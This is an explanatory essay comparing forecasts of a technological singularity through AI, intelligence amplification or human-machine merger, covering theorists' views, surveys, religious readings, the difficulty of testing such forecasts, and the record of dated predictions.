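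Bostrom's view has hardly changed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he thought it unlikely that healthy people would widely use brain-computer interfaces any time soon. In his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that the superintelligence will be an AI and considers only when people should launch it.

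Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", has always expected the singularity to come through AI, but his forecasts have moved later. In 2007 he thought a coordinated effort could bring the singularity by about 2016. In 2024 he expected human-level AGI by 2029 or 2030, possibly as early as 2027, with superintelligence a few years later.

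In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil still predicted the merger of humans and technology that he had forecast in 2005. In a lecture at MIT in October 2025, he again said that tiny robots would connect human brains to the cloud in the 2030s.

Hanson was still proposing brain emulation in 2019, when he answered a survey by Emerj, a company that researches the business uses of AI. He had become less optimistic about the timing, however. Emerj puts his date for the singularity in the 23rd century or later in one passage and in the 22nd in another. In 1998 he expected uploads sooner than either date, though the first uploads and the singularity need not come at the same time.

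| Theorist | Route expected | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge | AI | Preferred IA in 1993 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI | Welcomed it in 1998, now wants to stop it |
| Nick Bostrom | AI, or else emulation | Very little |
| Ben Goertzel | AI | The date, from about 2016 to about 2030 |
| Jaan Tallinn | AI | Now also pays for work on enhancing people |
| Ray Kurzweil | Merger | Nothing important |
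| Max More | Merger | No clear change since 1998 |
| Robin Hanson | Brain emulation | The date, which is now much later |
| David Pearce | Gene-edited people working with AI | No clear change since 2012 |

### A survey of 32 researchers

The views of nine theorists don't show what informed people in general believe. The one survey that asked about routes, by Emerj, covered only 32 researchers with doctorates, almost all of them in AI. AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* (2024) dates the survey to 2019. The researchers described in their own words how they thought we would reach the singularity, and Emerj sorted their answers into categories.

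By Emerj's count, 43% expected AI to develop general reasoning, and 24% expected AI to spread slowly into everything. Another 19%, or five people, expected a merger of humans and machines, and only Hanson proposed brain emulation. Some rejected the idea of a singularity. The AI researcher Roger Schank wrote that "the singularity is nonsense", and the roboticist Noel Sharkey expected machines to grow more intelligent in a direction unrelated to human intelligence.

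It's unclear what these are percentages of. If five people make up 19%, there were 26 or 27 answers, but no whole number of people out of 26 or 27 comes to 43%. Merger ranks as Emerj's most popular individual scenario only because Emerj split the eight people who expected AI to creep up on us into smaller groups.

Assuming nobody is counted twice, thirteen theorists expected AI of some kind. Eight expected gradual AI, three expected AI modelled on the brain and two expected an intelligence explosion. Five theorists expected a merger and one expected emulation.

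Even this count probably favours AI too much. Emerj defined the singularity as the point when computer intelligence surpasses human intelligence, so anyone who expected it to come from gene-edited humans would have had to dispute the definition. The results also have no separate category for IA. Emerj suspected that neuroscientists or nanotechnologists would have answered differently. In *When Will We Reach the Singularity?*, the first part of the survey report, Faggella adds that people who believe in the singularity may have been more willing to reply, though 21% of respondents said that it would probably never happen.

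The merger group also disagreed about timing. Two of the five expected the singularity by 2035, one between 2036 and 2060, and two between 2061 and 2100. Emerj guessed that the difference came from how soon they expected advances in biotechnology, but it hadn't asked them about this.

No newer or larger survey seems to have compared AI, IA and merger. The large surveys are mainly about machines. In October 2023, for example, 2,778 AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. Their combined estimate was a 50% chance by 2047. Someone who expected enhanced people to reach that level before machines could have given the same answer.

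Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller came closest to a larger comparison with a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked which research approaches would contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and people could choose more than one. The options included whole brain emulation but not enhancing people. About 46% of respondents who had attended AGI conferences chose emulation, but none of the most-cited AI researchers who replied did.

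### Profession

During the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky posted a parody of the King James Bible in which the Singularity appears to each man according to his profession. Vinge, the mathematician, sees a point where models break down. Hanson, the economist, sees rapid growth that economics can still describe. Yudkowsky, who calls himself a cognitive engineer, sees intelligence tearing up the foundations of the world. Each knows a little about the others' fields but mostly trusts his own.

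Some cases fit the joke well. Hanson's uploads are workers, and much of his writing about them concerns wages and growth. Geraci (2010) notes in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that Kevin Warwick, unlike most popular writers on AI, expects people to add computers to their brains instead of abandoning their bodies. Warwick was a professor of cybernetics who had surgeons implant electrodes in a nerve in his arm.

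But More, Bostrom and Pearce are all philosophers, and they chose merger, AI and gene editing respectively. Five people in Emerj's survey expected merger, though almost all the respondents were AI researchers. Profession may influence how theorists describe the singularity more than which route they expect.

The community a researcher belongs to seems to matter more. Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely superintelligence was to follow within 30 years of human-level AI. According to Faggella, the people from the AGI conferences said 90% and the most-cited researchers said 50%, though both groups consisted mostly of technical AI researchers. People may have been persuaded at the conferences, or they may have attended because they already agreed.

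The survey is also a poor guide to opinion in the field. *Making AI Inevitable*, the study of long-term predictions, points out that only 31% of the people invited took part, and that about 68% of those came from conferences the survey's organisers had run.

### Different definitions

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Kurzweil expects machines to do nearly all of our thinking by 2045 and calls the result a merger. Someone who expected the same outcome might call it an AI singularity, because biological thinking would be only a small part of it.

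Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen critics in 1998, thought the singularity had arguably already happened, since companies can build things that no single person understands. Hanson could have agreed that companies do this without calling it a singularity.

What counts as intelligence is also partly a question of words. According to *Making AI Inevitable*, philosophers such as John Searle hold that intelligence can only be biological. On that view, nobody can build an artificial intelligence, and enhancing living minds is the only way to reach a higher level. Pearce comes close to this view because he doubts that computers can be conscious. If he is wrong about consciousness, his mistake is factual, and a better definition wouldn't correct it.

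Most of the disagreement would remain even if the theorists used the same definitions, because they forecast different events. Max More expected a gradual surge, while Yudkowsky expected a machine that might pass through the decisive stage before anyone noticed.

### How hard each route looks

Theorists probably favor different routes because they disagree about which problems are hard. In 1998, for example, Bostrom and Hanson both thought that copying a brain would produce a capable mind even if nobody understood how it worked. But Bostrom thought that programmers would probably succeed before anyone copied a brain. Hanson thought that AI's record up to then suggested that intelligence depends on a great many small insights, which take years of reading and experience to accumulate and which a copied brain would already have.

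Yudkowsky thought AI depended on a few big discoveries, so it seemed to him almost within reach. Hanson may have been right that intelligence needs many small insights but wrong that scanning brains was the easiest way to get them. Today's AI systems learned a great many of them from human writing instead.

Tallinn and Kurzweil also disagree about how hard it will be to connect brains to computers. Given the same progress in AI, Kurzweil thinks there will be time to do this and expects a merger, while Tallinn doubts it and expects humans to miss the chance.

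The progress of AI since 1998 has changed fewer minds than it should have if the theorists' views depended only on estimates of difficulty. Vinge had already changed his mind before most of that progress happened. Kurzweil hasn't needed to, because he also forecast rapid progress in AI. Hanson's confidence in emulation is harder to explain, though in 2019 he could still reasonably say that AI had a long way to go.

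*Making AI Inevitable* argues that such debates depend less on technical knowledge than on three broader questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether innovation will keep accelerating. The quarrel between Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis is about the last. Modis supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book, but thinks that the growth it shows will level off in an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil replied that they only disagree about when. (Modis's method has had its own trouble. In 2005 he expected the share of people using the internet to level off at about 72%, and in the United States it is now around 92%.)

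These assumptions explain who expects a singularity better than they explain which scenario each theorist expects. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both believe that intelligence can exist outside biology and that progress can accelerate enormously, but they expect different kinds of mind.

### Hope and religion

People may also believe in the scenario they would most like to see. Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues in detail that something like this is true of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He calls their view "Apocalyptic AI" because it resembles ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation.

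In those writings, God is about to defeat evil and set up a new kingdom. Ordinary bodies are unfit for it, so the saved receive glorified bodies and live there forever. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, evolution takes God's role. The body is inadequate because it learns slowly, forgets and dies, and people escape it by uploading their minds into machines. Future minds may also bring back the dead as very accurate simulations. Kurzweil has called his own work a spiritual quest.

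The comparison predicts which scenario a hopeful person will choose. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, observe that in Moravec's and Kurzweil's story, people can match superior machines only by merging with them. If the machines advanced without people, the new kingdom would arrive but no one would be saved. This would explain why both men give human minds a place in it.

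It might also explain why they have little long-term interest in biology. Geraci finds that these writers usually treat biotechnology as a way to gain some extra years of health before uploading becomes possible. But a simpler reason to prefer machines is that transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons, which could persuade someone with no religious longings.

Geraci supports his argument with a comparison to Japan. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, and when Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed ceremonies for them. Geraci thinks this helps explain why people there welcomed robots without expecting to become them. He may be right, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and people can welcome factory robots without predicting anything about superintelligence.

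The philosopher Diane Proudfoot also sees close parallels between uploading and religious immortality. She suggests that people may be drawn to both because they fear death and want to believe that some part of them will survive it. She accepts that this does not make the singularity hypothesis false. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen replied that fear of death might not even be needed to explain the attraction, because belief in an afterlife is so widespread that an atheist could absorb it and then look for a scientific version.

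Several of the people in the 1998 debate had made the same complaint themselves. More wrote that the singularity combined technological excitement with the essence of Christian apocalyptic hopes. Brin compared it to earlier enthusiasms for Marxism, nuclear power and space colonies, then said that he thought a singularity was highly likely because the alternatives were too awful. (That is an unusually frank statement of the problem.)

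According to The Guardian's *God in the Machine*, many transhumanists, including Kurzweil, answer that they are continuing the Enlightenment and that their philosophy is based on reason and evidence. Kurzweil jokingly replied "Not yet" when the makers of a documentary about him asked whether God exists.

Vinge had a better answer to people who called the singularity a "Rapture of the Nerds". He said in 2010 that a world full of intelligent objects would be more like animism than the apocalypse, and that people could find religious analogies everywhere because technology was now dealing with the deepest questions about the mind. If every scenario resembles some religion, the resemblance can't be a reason to reject any particular one. The comparison with animism also fits rather well with what Geraci says about Japan.

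Hope explains some theorists' predictions much better than others'. More and Kurzweil expect a future they would like to be part of, as Yudkowsky did in 1998. But Yudkowsky and Tallinn now expect the scenario they fear, and they support work on one they prefer. Vinge moved away from intelligence amplification even though he knew many people found it comforting.

One could answer that fear of AI is also religious, since an apocalypse has victims. Geraci and Robinson report the scholar Beth Singler's argument that anxiety is the source of both the hope and the despair. That may be true of how people feel about AI, but if the same anxiety can produce either feeling, we can't use it to predict which scenario a person will consider most likely.

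Vinge suspected that his own interest in the subject came from some inner need, and he thought that any thinker who denied such a bias was at least deceiving himself. He felt a strong emotional pull when he read Yudkowsky's 1998 essay, and took this as a reason to be careful with it. The essay presented the singularity as both good and inevitable. Vinge said that this combination had helped many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not they were true, but added that it is sometimes true.

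## Why the question resists direct testing

Theorists can't settle their disagreement with an experiment, partly because a singularity would be a unique event and partly because they don't agree on what to measure. Their hopes and fears therefore matter much more than they would if an experiment could settle it.

### Obstacles to a test

A singularity would happen at most once, so nobody can check a theorist's probabilities the way they can check a weather forecaster's, by seeing whether it rains on about seventy of the hundred days given a 70% chance of rain. Suppose one theorist gives the AI scenario 70%, another gives it 30%, and AI then comes first. The result favours the first theorist by 7 to 3, which is hardly stronger than the evidence from a single toss of heads that a coin has two heads. The second theorist's estimate could still have been reasonable, because events with a 30% chance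 happen often.

The lack of repetition also stops people from getting better at prediction. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, drew on research showing that experts make good judgements when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right. Most people who predict the first human-level machine get no feedback.

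Even if one scenario clearly happens first, part of the question will stay open, because nobody can observe how the others would have turned out. If machines surpass us first, that won't prove that Vinge was wrong in 1993 to call intelligence amplification the easier route, since people have spent vastly more on AI than on enhancing themselves. To find out which route was easier, we would have to see what would have happened with the budgets swapped.

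Armstrong and Sotala suggest a modest substitute for direct testing, which is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently in some respect a forecasting model ignores, and ask whether the model's prediction would still hold. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, seemed to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophes. Hanson's model, which uses the timing of farming and industry to forecast another jump in growth, conflicted with many plausible beliefs about the past. For example, someone who thinks the Industrial Revolution depended on Protestantism, and Protestantism on the accident of Martin Luther, can't also think the date of the Industrial Revolution was inevitable. The exercise helps find hidden assumptions, but two people may still imagine the alternative history differently.

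It would also be hard to say when anyone had won. An IQ score only ranks a person among other people. A score of 200 would mean about one person in 76 billion, roughly nine times the number alive, so nobody could calibrate a test at that level, let alone far above it. Eden discusses a more general measure, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 for people, animals and machines alike:

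universal intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here *V* is how well the agent does in an environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count most, and one whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The definition covers anything that acts, but no procedure can calculate *K* in general. Eden notes that nobody had yet shown that the measure works in practice.

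With a merged mind, it is also unclear what to test. An examiner can take away a candidate's phone but not the half of her mind that runs in a data centre, so the test may mostly measure the data centre.

Hutter describes a society of uploaded minds running on faster and faster computers, an extreme case in which nobody would notice an intelligence explosion. If everything inside speeds up together, its members notice nothing unusual. Outsiders see activity too fast to follow, and they might not even recognise it as thought, because perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has really happened in this case.

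Loose labels cause trouble much sooner than that. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict. The proof came in November 2026, with AI. The same facts allow someone who favours the AI scenario to count the proof as a success for machines and someone who favours IA to count it as a success for mathematicians with better tools.

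Implants would cause similar arguments. Hutter thinks any intelligence explosion in an augmented brain would happen in the artificial part, so he could classify a case as AI that Kurzweil would classify as merger.

Finally, forecasting a singularity can affect the event, unlike forecasting an eclipse. *Making AI Inevitable* argues that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be mainly because enough powerful competitors believed it was, since each has a reason to hurry if it expects a rival to build it first. Hutter observed in 2012 that belief in the singularity had grown along with new conferences and projects on AGI, but found it hard to tell which had caused the other. Geraci thinks such beliefs had become credible enough to make possible Singularity University, a California school founded by Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis.

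A forecast can also help prevent the outcome it predicts. If governments adopted Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to halt AI and enhance people first, and an IA singularity followed, everyone who had predicted an AI singularity would appear to have been wrong, even though warnings about AI had helped cause that outcome.

### Vinge's wall

Vinge doubted that we could know much about the world after any kind of singularity. He described "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which things are unknowable, because we would understand superhuman minds about as well as goldfish understand us. If he was right, we might not be able to tell even afterwards which kind had happened, because we wouldn't know how the world would differ after each.

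In the 1998 debate, Hanson objected to the goldfish analogy. He argued that goldfish can't understand us because they can't handle abstract ideas at all, as humans can, and not because they are a certain number of steps below us on a ladder of intelligence. Even some very stupid computer programs, he wrote, can understand almost anything explained to them in enough detail. He also pointed out that people had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. Hanson expected our view of the future to become gradually less clear the further ahead we look, as it always has.

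The phrase "in enough detail" may be a problem, because an explanation that took a thousand years to read wouldn't be much use to us. But Hanson could answer that we seldom need the whole explanation, just as you can predict that a grandmaster will beat you without understanding her moves.

Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and replied that useful predictions rarely require certainty. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. More originally, Nielsen suggested working out what even a dominant AI could not do. If relativity is right, it can't send signals faster than light. It also can't build a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Physicists proved that in 1982, using only facts they had known since the 1920s, so theories we already have may imply many more such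 limits.

Nielsen took another example from computer science, the Succinct Circuit Value problem. The task is to find the output of an enormous circuit, given only a short description of it, and no program on an ordinary computer can do this efficiently. These limits are much better established than most claims about the future. But they apply to enhanced people and merged minds as well as to machines, so they don't help us choose between the scenarios.

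Bostrom thought that unpredictability was a stronger claim than its supporters realised. It means that we can't know what will follow a singularity, not just that we don't, in which case there would be no point in trying to make one go well. He predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he thought we could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. He also expected a superintelligence to keep the values its makers gave it, so anyone who knew what they wanted could work out roughly where the world was heading.

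That last prediction depends on the makers succeeding. Bostrom allowed for mistakes in 1998, and by the time he wrote *Superintelligence* he thought they were very hard to avoid. He also admitted that knowing a superintelligence's goal might not let us predict much. If its goal were to maximize pleasure, we still couldn't say what arrangement of matter would produce the most.

Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he conceded that the milder one, that progress would be harder to understand than before, was more credible. In his 2010 talk, he still answered "no" to the question of whether we had learned any more about the aftermath, but he thought the run-up to a singularity should be easier to study. The dispute between AI, IA and HTM is mostly about the run-up, so even someone who believes the aftermath is unknowable can look for evidence from before the singularity.

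### Science or faith

*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) argues that people who believe in a singularity have no evidence for it. It compares the belief that one will come within a century to religious belief, since both concern something momentous that nobody has seen. It distinguishes three kinds of believer: a rationalist has a proof or a convincing argument, an empiricist has directly perceived the thing in question, and a fideist believes without evidence, or even against it. Bringsjord and Bringsjord think that the abstract arguments for a singularity fail, and nobody has perceived one, so they conclude that its believers are fideists. They add that what we do perceive counts against a singularity, because a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to hold a conversation.

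In a fuller version, written with Paul Bello, they challenged Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI. They argued that the premise isn't certain, because it is consistent to suppose that human minds can carry out infinite calculations that no ordinary computer can, in which case no program will ever reach the human level. That is true, but it does little to weaken Chalmers's claim, which was only that the premise is plausible, since a consistent supposition can still be very unlikely. The three also took "the singularity" to mean the arrival of superhuman machines, so even if they are right, their charge applies only to the AI scenario.

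Vinge replied that pure rationalism isn't much use outside mathematics. People who plan for an uncertain future usually write several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is happening. He granted that some of the people involved might be acting on faith, but said this was fine. Without faith, entrepreneurs would fail less often, but we would lose some wonderful inventions.

The three grounds for belief leave out most of the evidence that people use. Nobody can prove or perceive in advance that there will be another influenza pandemic, but the record of past pandemics is a good reason to expect one. The critics' own example of the toddler also shows that observations can support or undermine belief in the AI scenario. If a machine's inability to talk like a small child was evidence against the singularity in 2011, then the fluency of today's language models must be evidence for it, though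 it may not be strong evidence.

*Making AI Inevitable* makes a narrower criticism that is harder to rebut. Anyone who is certain that AGI will transform society must also be certain of the answers to the study's three broad questions, about biology, prediction and acceleration. Nobody can prove those answers, so the study concludes that such certainty relies on "a sort of faith in technology". People who think a transformation is only probable have much less to prove.

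Eden separates careful hypotheses from what he calls "pulp" singularities, such as the robot uprisings in films. He says pulp singularities are not scientific hypotheses, and complains that critics often attack a film's plot and believe they have refuted a theory.

Whether the careful versions are scientific depends on how people state them. The prediction that there will be a singularity by 2045 can be proved wrong, but no amount of waiting can disprove the prediction that there will be one some day. Chalmers's argument lies in between, because he sets a limit of centuries but adds the condition "absent defeaters". If nothing had happened after 500 years, his supporters could still say that a defeater, such as a war, had prevented a singularity.

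Armstrong and Sotala recommend looking for the part of a claim that could turn out false, even if the claim wasn't intended as a prediction. John Searle, for instance, argued that running a program can never be enough to make a machine conscious. No behaviour could refute this, since a machine might behave just like a conscious being and still feel nothing. But someone who agrees with Searle should expect a modified brain to seem conscious before a program does, and that expectation could turn out to be wrong.

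Each of our scenarios has parts like this. Brain emulation depends on a detailed enough model of a nervous system behaving as the original does, which researchers can already check on worms and flies. Embryo selection depends on the chosen children doing better than their siblings, and the method has failed if they don't. An intelligence explosion requires machines that can repeatedly design better machines. A scenario is much harder to refute than any of its parts, because its supporters can usually replace a part that fails.

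### One report, three readings

Indirect evidence can still make one scenario more probable than another. How much it shifts the probabilities depends on how likely we would be to see that evidence if each scenario were true. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each scenario's starting probability by that likelihood, then divide each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

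Suppose an observer assumes that there will be a singularity of some kind, and starts with 50% for AI, 30% for IA and 20% for HTM. A large laboratory then announces that AI assistants do most of its research. The observer thinks there is an 80% chance of such an announcement in a world that is heading for the AI scenario, and a 30% chance in a world heading for either of the others. (All of these numbers are invented.)

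| Scenario | Starting probability | Likelihood | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 73% |
| IA | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 16% |
| HTM | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 11% |

A second observer starts from the same probabilities and believes the same announcement, but she regards AI assistants as tools that amplify the researchers. She would expect to see them in any of the three scenarios, so she gives the announcement a likelihood of 0.8 under each. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 gives 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. Dividing these by their total of 0.80 gives her original probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

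More data of the same kind would widen their disagreement. After three independent announcements, the first observer would be 95% confident in AI and the second would still be at 50%. A third observer might think that assistants doing most of the research is what successful amplification looks like, and assign each announcement a likelihood of 0.3 under AI, 0.8 under IA and 0.3 under HTM. One announcement would raise his probability for IA from 30% to 53%.

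The three observers agree about what happened and where they started. They disagree only about the likelihoods, because they classify an AI assistant differently. To make progress, they need an observation that they would all classify in the same way. For example, they would probably agree that models that kept improving after the staff stopped directing them would be much more likely in the AI scenario. They should also write down their likelihoods beforehand, because it is easy to decide afterwards that you had expected the result.

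### The record of dated predictions

Dates are the easiest part of a forecast to check. The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine that Good expected. This is evidence against his forecast but does not refute it, because he claimed only that the machine was more likely than not.

Vinge's predicted period for a singularity, 2005 to 2030, has four years left as of December 2026. He was right that no singularity would occur before 2005. In 2010 he kept the same dates and said that, barring a catastrophe, a singularity was the most likely outcome for the fairly near future.

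He also set a tighter deadline in his 1993 paper, which he opened by predicting that within thirty years we would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". The thirty years ended in 2023, and it is hard to say whether he was right. He will have a fair claim that we had the means in time if machines surpass us by 2030 with improved versions of the methods of 2023, but not if progress stalls.

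Kurzweil has given critics many more predictions to check. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made detailed forecasts for 2009, 2019 and later years. IEEE Spectrum reports that he first counted 108 predictions for 2009 and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, a success rate of 94%. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed 147 predictions for the same year and judged 127 (86%) correct, adding that even the wrong ones were not all wrong.

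Others have judged Kurzweil's forecasts much less generously. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong published an independent check, *Assessing Kurzweil*, in which nine assessors rated 42% of the forecasts for 2009 true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers rated only 30% true and 57% false. The forecasts for 2019 did worse. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements of 105 predictions and rated more than half of the predictions strongly wrong.

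Some of the gap comes from vague wording. The volunteers disagreed most about a prediction that computing would be everywhere, so a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue. More than 46% couldn't decide about the prediction that people would fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own wiring. Some of the gap also comes from how scorers count. If a sentence makes three claims and two are right, one scorer can record a single failure while another records two successes out of three.

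A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* adds that scorers may not know a technology already exists, while Kurzweil tends to think technologies are more advanced and widespread than they are.

Whether people can merge with machines before the machines surpass them is largely a question of timing. Some readers suggest that Kurzweil is merely early, and that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. That would be a real achievement, but it would not help his case for merger much.

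Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950. They found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. The years varied so much that two predictions were commonly fifty years apart. A little over a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A date that near makes the subject seem important, but the predictor is unlikely to be embarrassed by it during their present career.

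Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of an edited version of the data, found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's ages and how long they expected to wait. This is some evidence that fear of death doesn't produce the dates, since older people would then be expected to predict shorter waits, though it could still attract people to the subject.

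The study's best-known finding was a mistake. It reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a column in the spreadsheet that recorded how people had arrived at their dates, not whether they were experts. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction, and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had made their data freely available. Armstrong then compared the groups properly:

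| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

So the groups do differ, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, and a difference doesn't show which group is right. The paper's comparison of the 15 predictions that had already failed with the rest is also weaker than it looks. Both had much the same pattern of waiting times, which seemed to suggest that people were still making the old mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that comparing failed predictions with all predictions isn't the same as comparing old ones with new ones. A prediction can't fail until its date has passed, so the failures leave out, for example, a 1970 prediction that AI would come in 2050.

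The study is still a good reason to distrust confident dates, including some that may turn out to be right. Anyone who said in 2010 that AI was 16 to 25 years away chose a date between 2026 and 2035. If human-level AI arrives in that period, the prediction will look like foresight even if the forecaster was only repeating a customary figure. We also can't use the study to judge whether people who expect AI forecast better than those who expect IA or merger, because all 95 predictions were about machines.

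### What to watch for

In 1998 Vinge suggested looking for signs along the way, and he first described how a singularity might fail to happen. The most that software can do might increase only with the logarithm of hardware power. Going from a thousand units of computing power to a million would then double what software could do, and doubling it again would take a trillion units. In such a world, large software projects would keep collapsing, and there would be no singularity.

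Some large projects would fail whether or not a singularity was coming, so Vinge proposed a better sign than failure. He would bet on stagnation if programmers kept specifying exactly how their biggest systems should work, and on a singularity if they turned to methods more like biology, whose results they couldn't fully predict. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in terms borrowed from animals. This was a good guess, though a little early. Engineers now train the leading AI systems instead of writing out their rules, and then have to study how the systems behave.

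His other signs were economic. The best research groups would no longer face severe shortages of scientists and engineers, and technology would cause lasting unemployment instead of moving people into new jobs. AI companies' reports about their own research are early evidence of the first sign. Unemployment is harder to interpret, because recessions also cause it.

These signs are more useful for telling a singularity from stagnation than for telling the scenarios apart. For example, a generation of enhanced scientists would also end a shortage of researchers. The results in the next table would be more specific to each scenario.

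| Scenario | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Models improve at a steady or rising pace for several generations with no human direction | Without human direction, each generation improves less than the last, even with more computing power |
| IA | As AI gets better, trained people using it solve a growing share of the problems it fails on alone | That share falls towards zero |
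| HTM | People with a direct link to an AI solve problems that they can't solve with the same AI on a screen | Making the link ten times faster doesn't improve their results |

The AI test needs a measure that stays useful as models improve. It could use the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If the models halve that requirement in six months, then halve it again in five months and again in four, their progress is accelerating. A laboratory could try this with small models, but the result might not hold for large ones. Trying it with the most capable models would come close to starting the AI scenario that the test is meant to assess.

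The IA test has to allow for a better AI leaving people fewer problems to solve. Suppose an AI solves 60 problems out of 100 on its own, and people using it solve 76. Two years later, a new AI solves 80 alone, and people using it solve 82. The people's contribution has dropped from 16 problems to 2, partly because the new AI left fewer unsolved. A fairer measure is the share of the AI's failures that people corrected. That share still fell, from 40% (16 of 40) to 10% (2 of 20), so this result would count against IA. Experiments on human-AI teams have mostly tested one system at one time, which can't reveal a trend.

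In the HTM test, volunteers can serve as their own comparison group by working on similar problems with the same AI, using the implant on some days and a screen on others. If a faster link made no difference, the limit would probably be in the person, as the estimate of ten bits per second for human thought suggests. That would count against gradual merger but not against brain emulation, which doesn't need a link. If the link did help, researchers would still have to check whether the machine had become part of the person's thinking or was just a quicker tool. Nobody can run this test until implants can send far more information into the brain than they do now, whereas the IA test needs only volunteers, ordinary computers and a few years.
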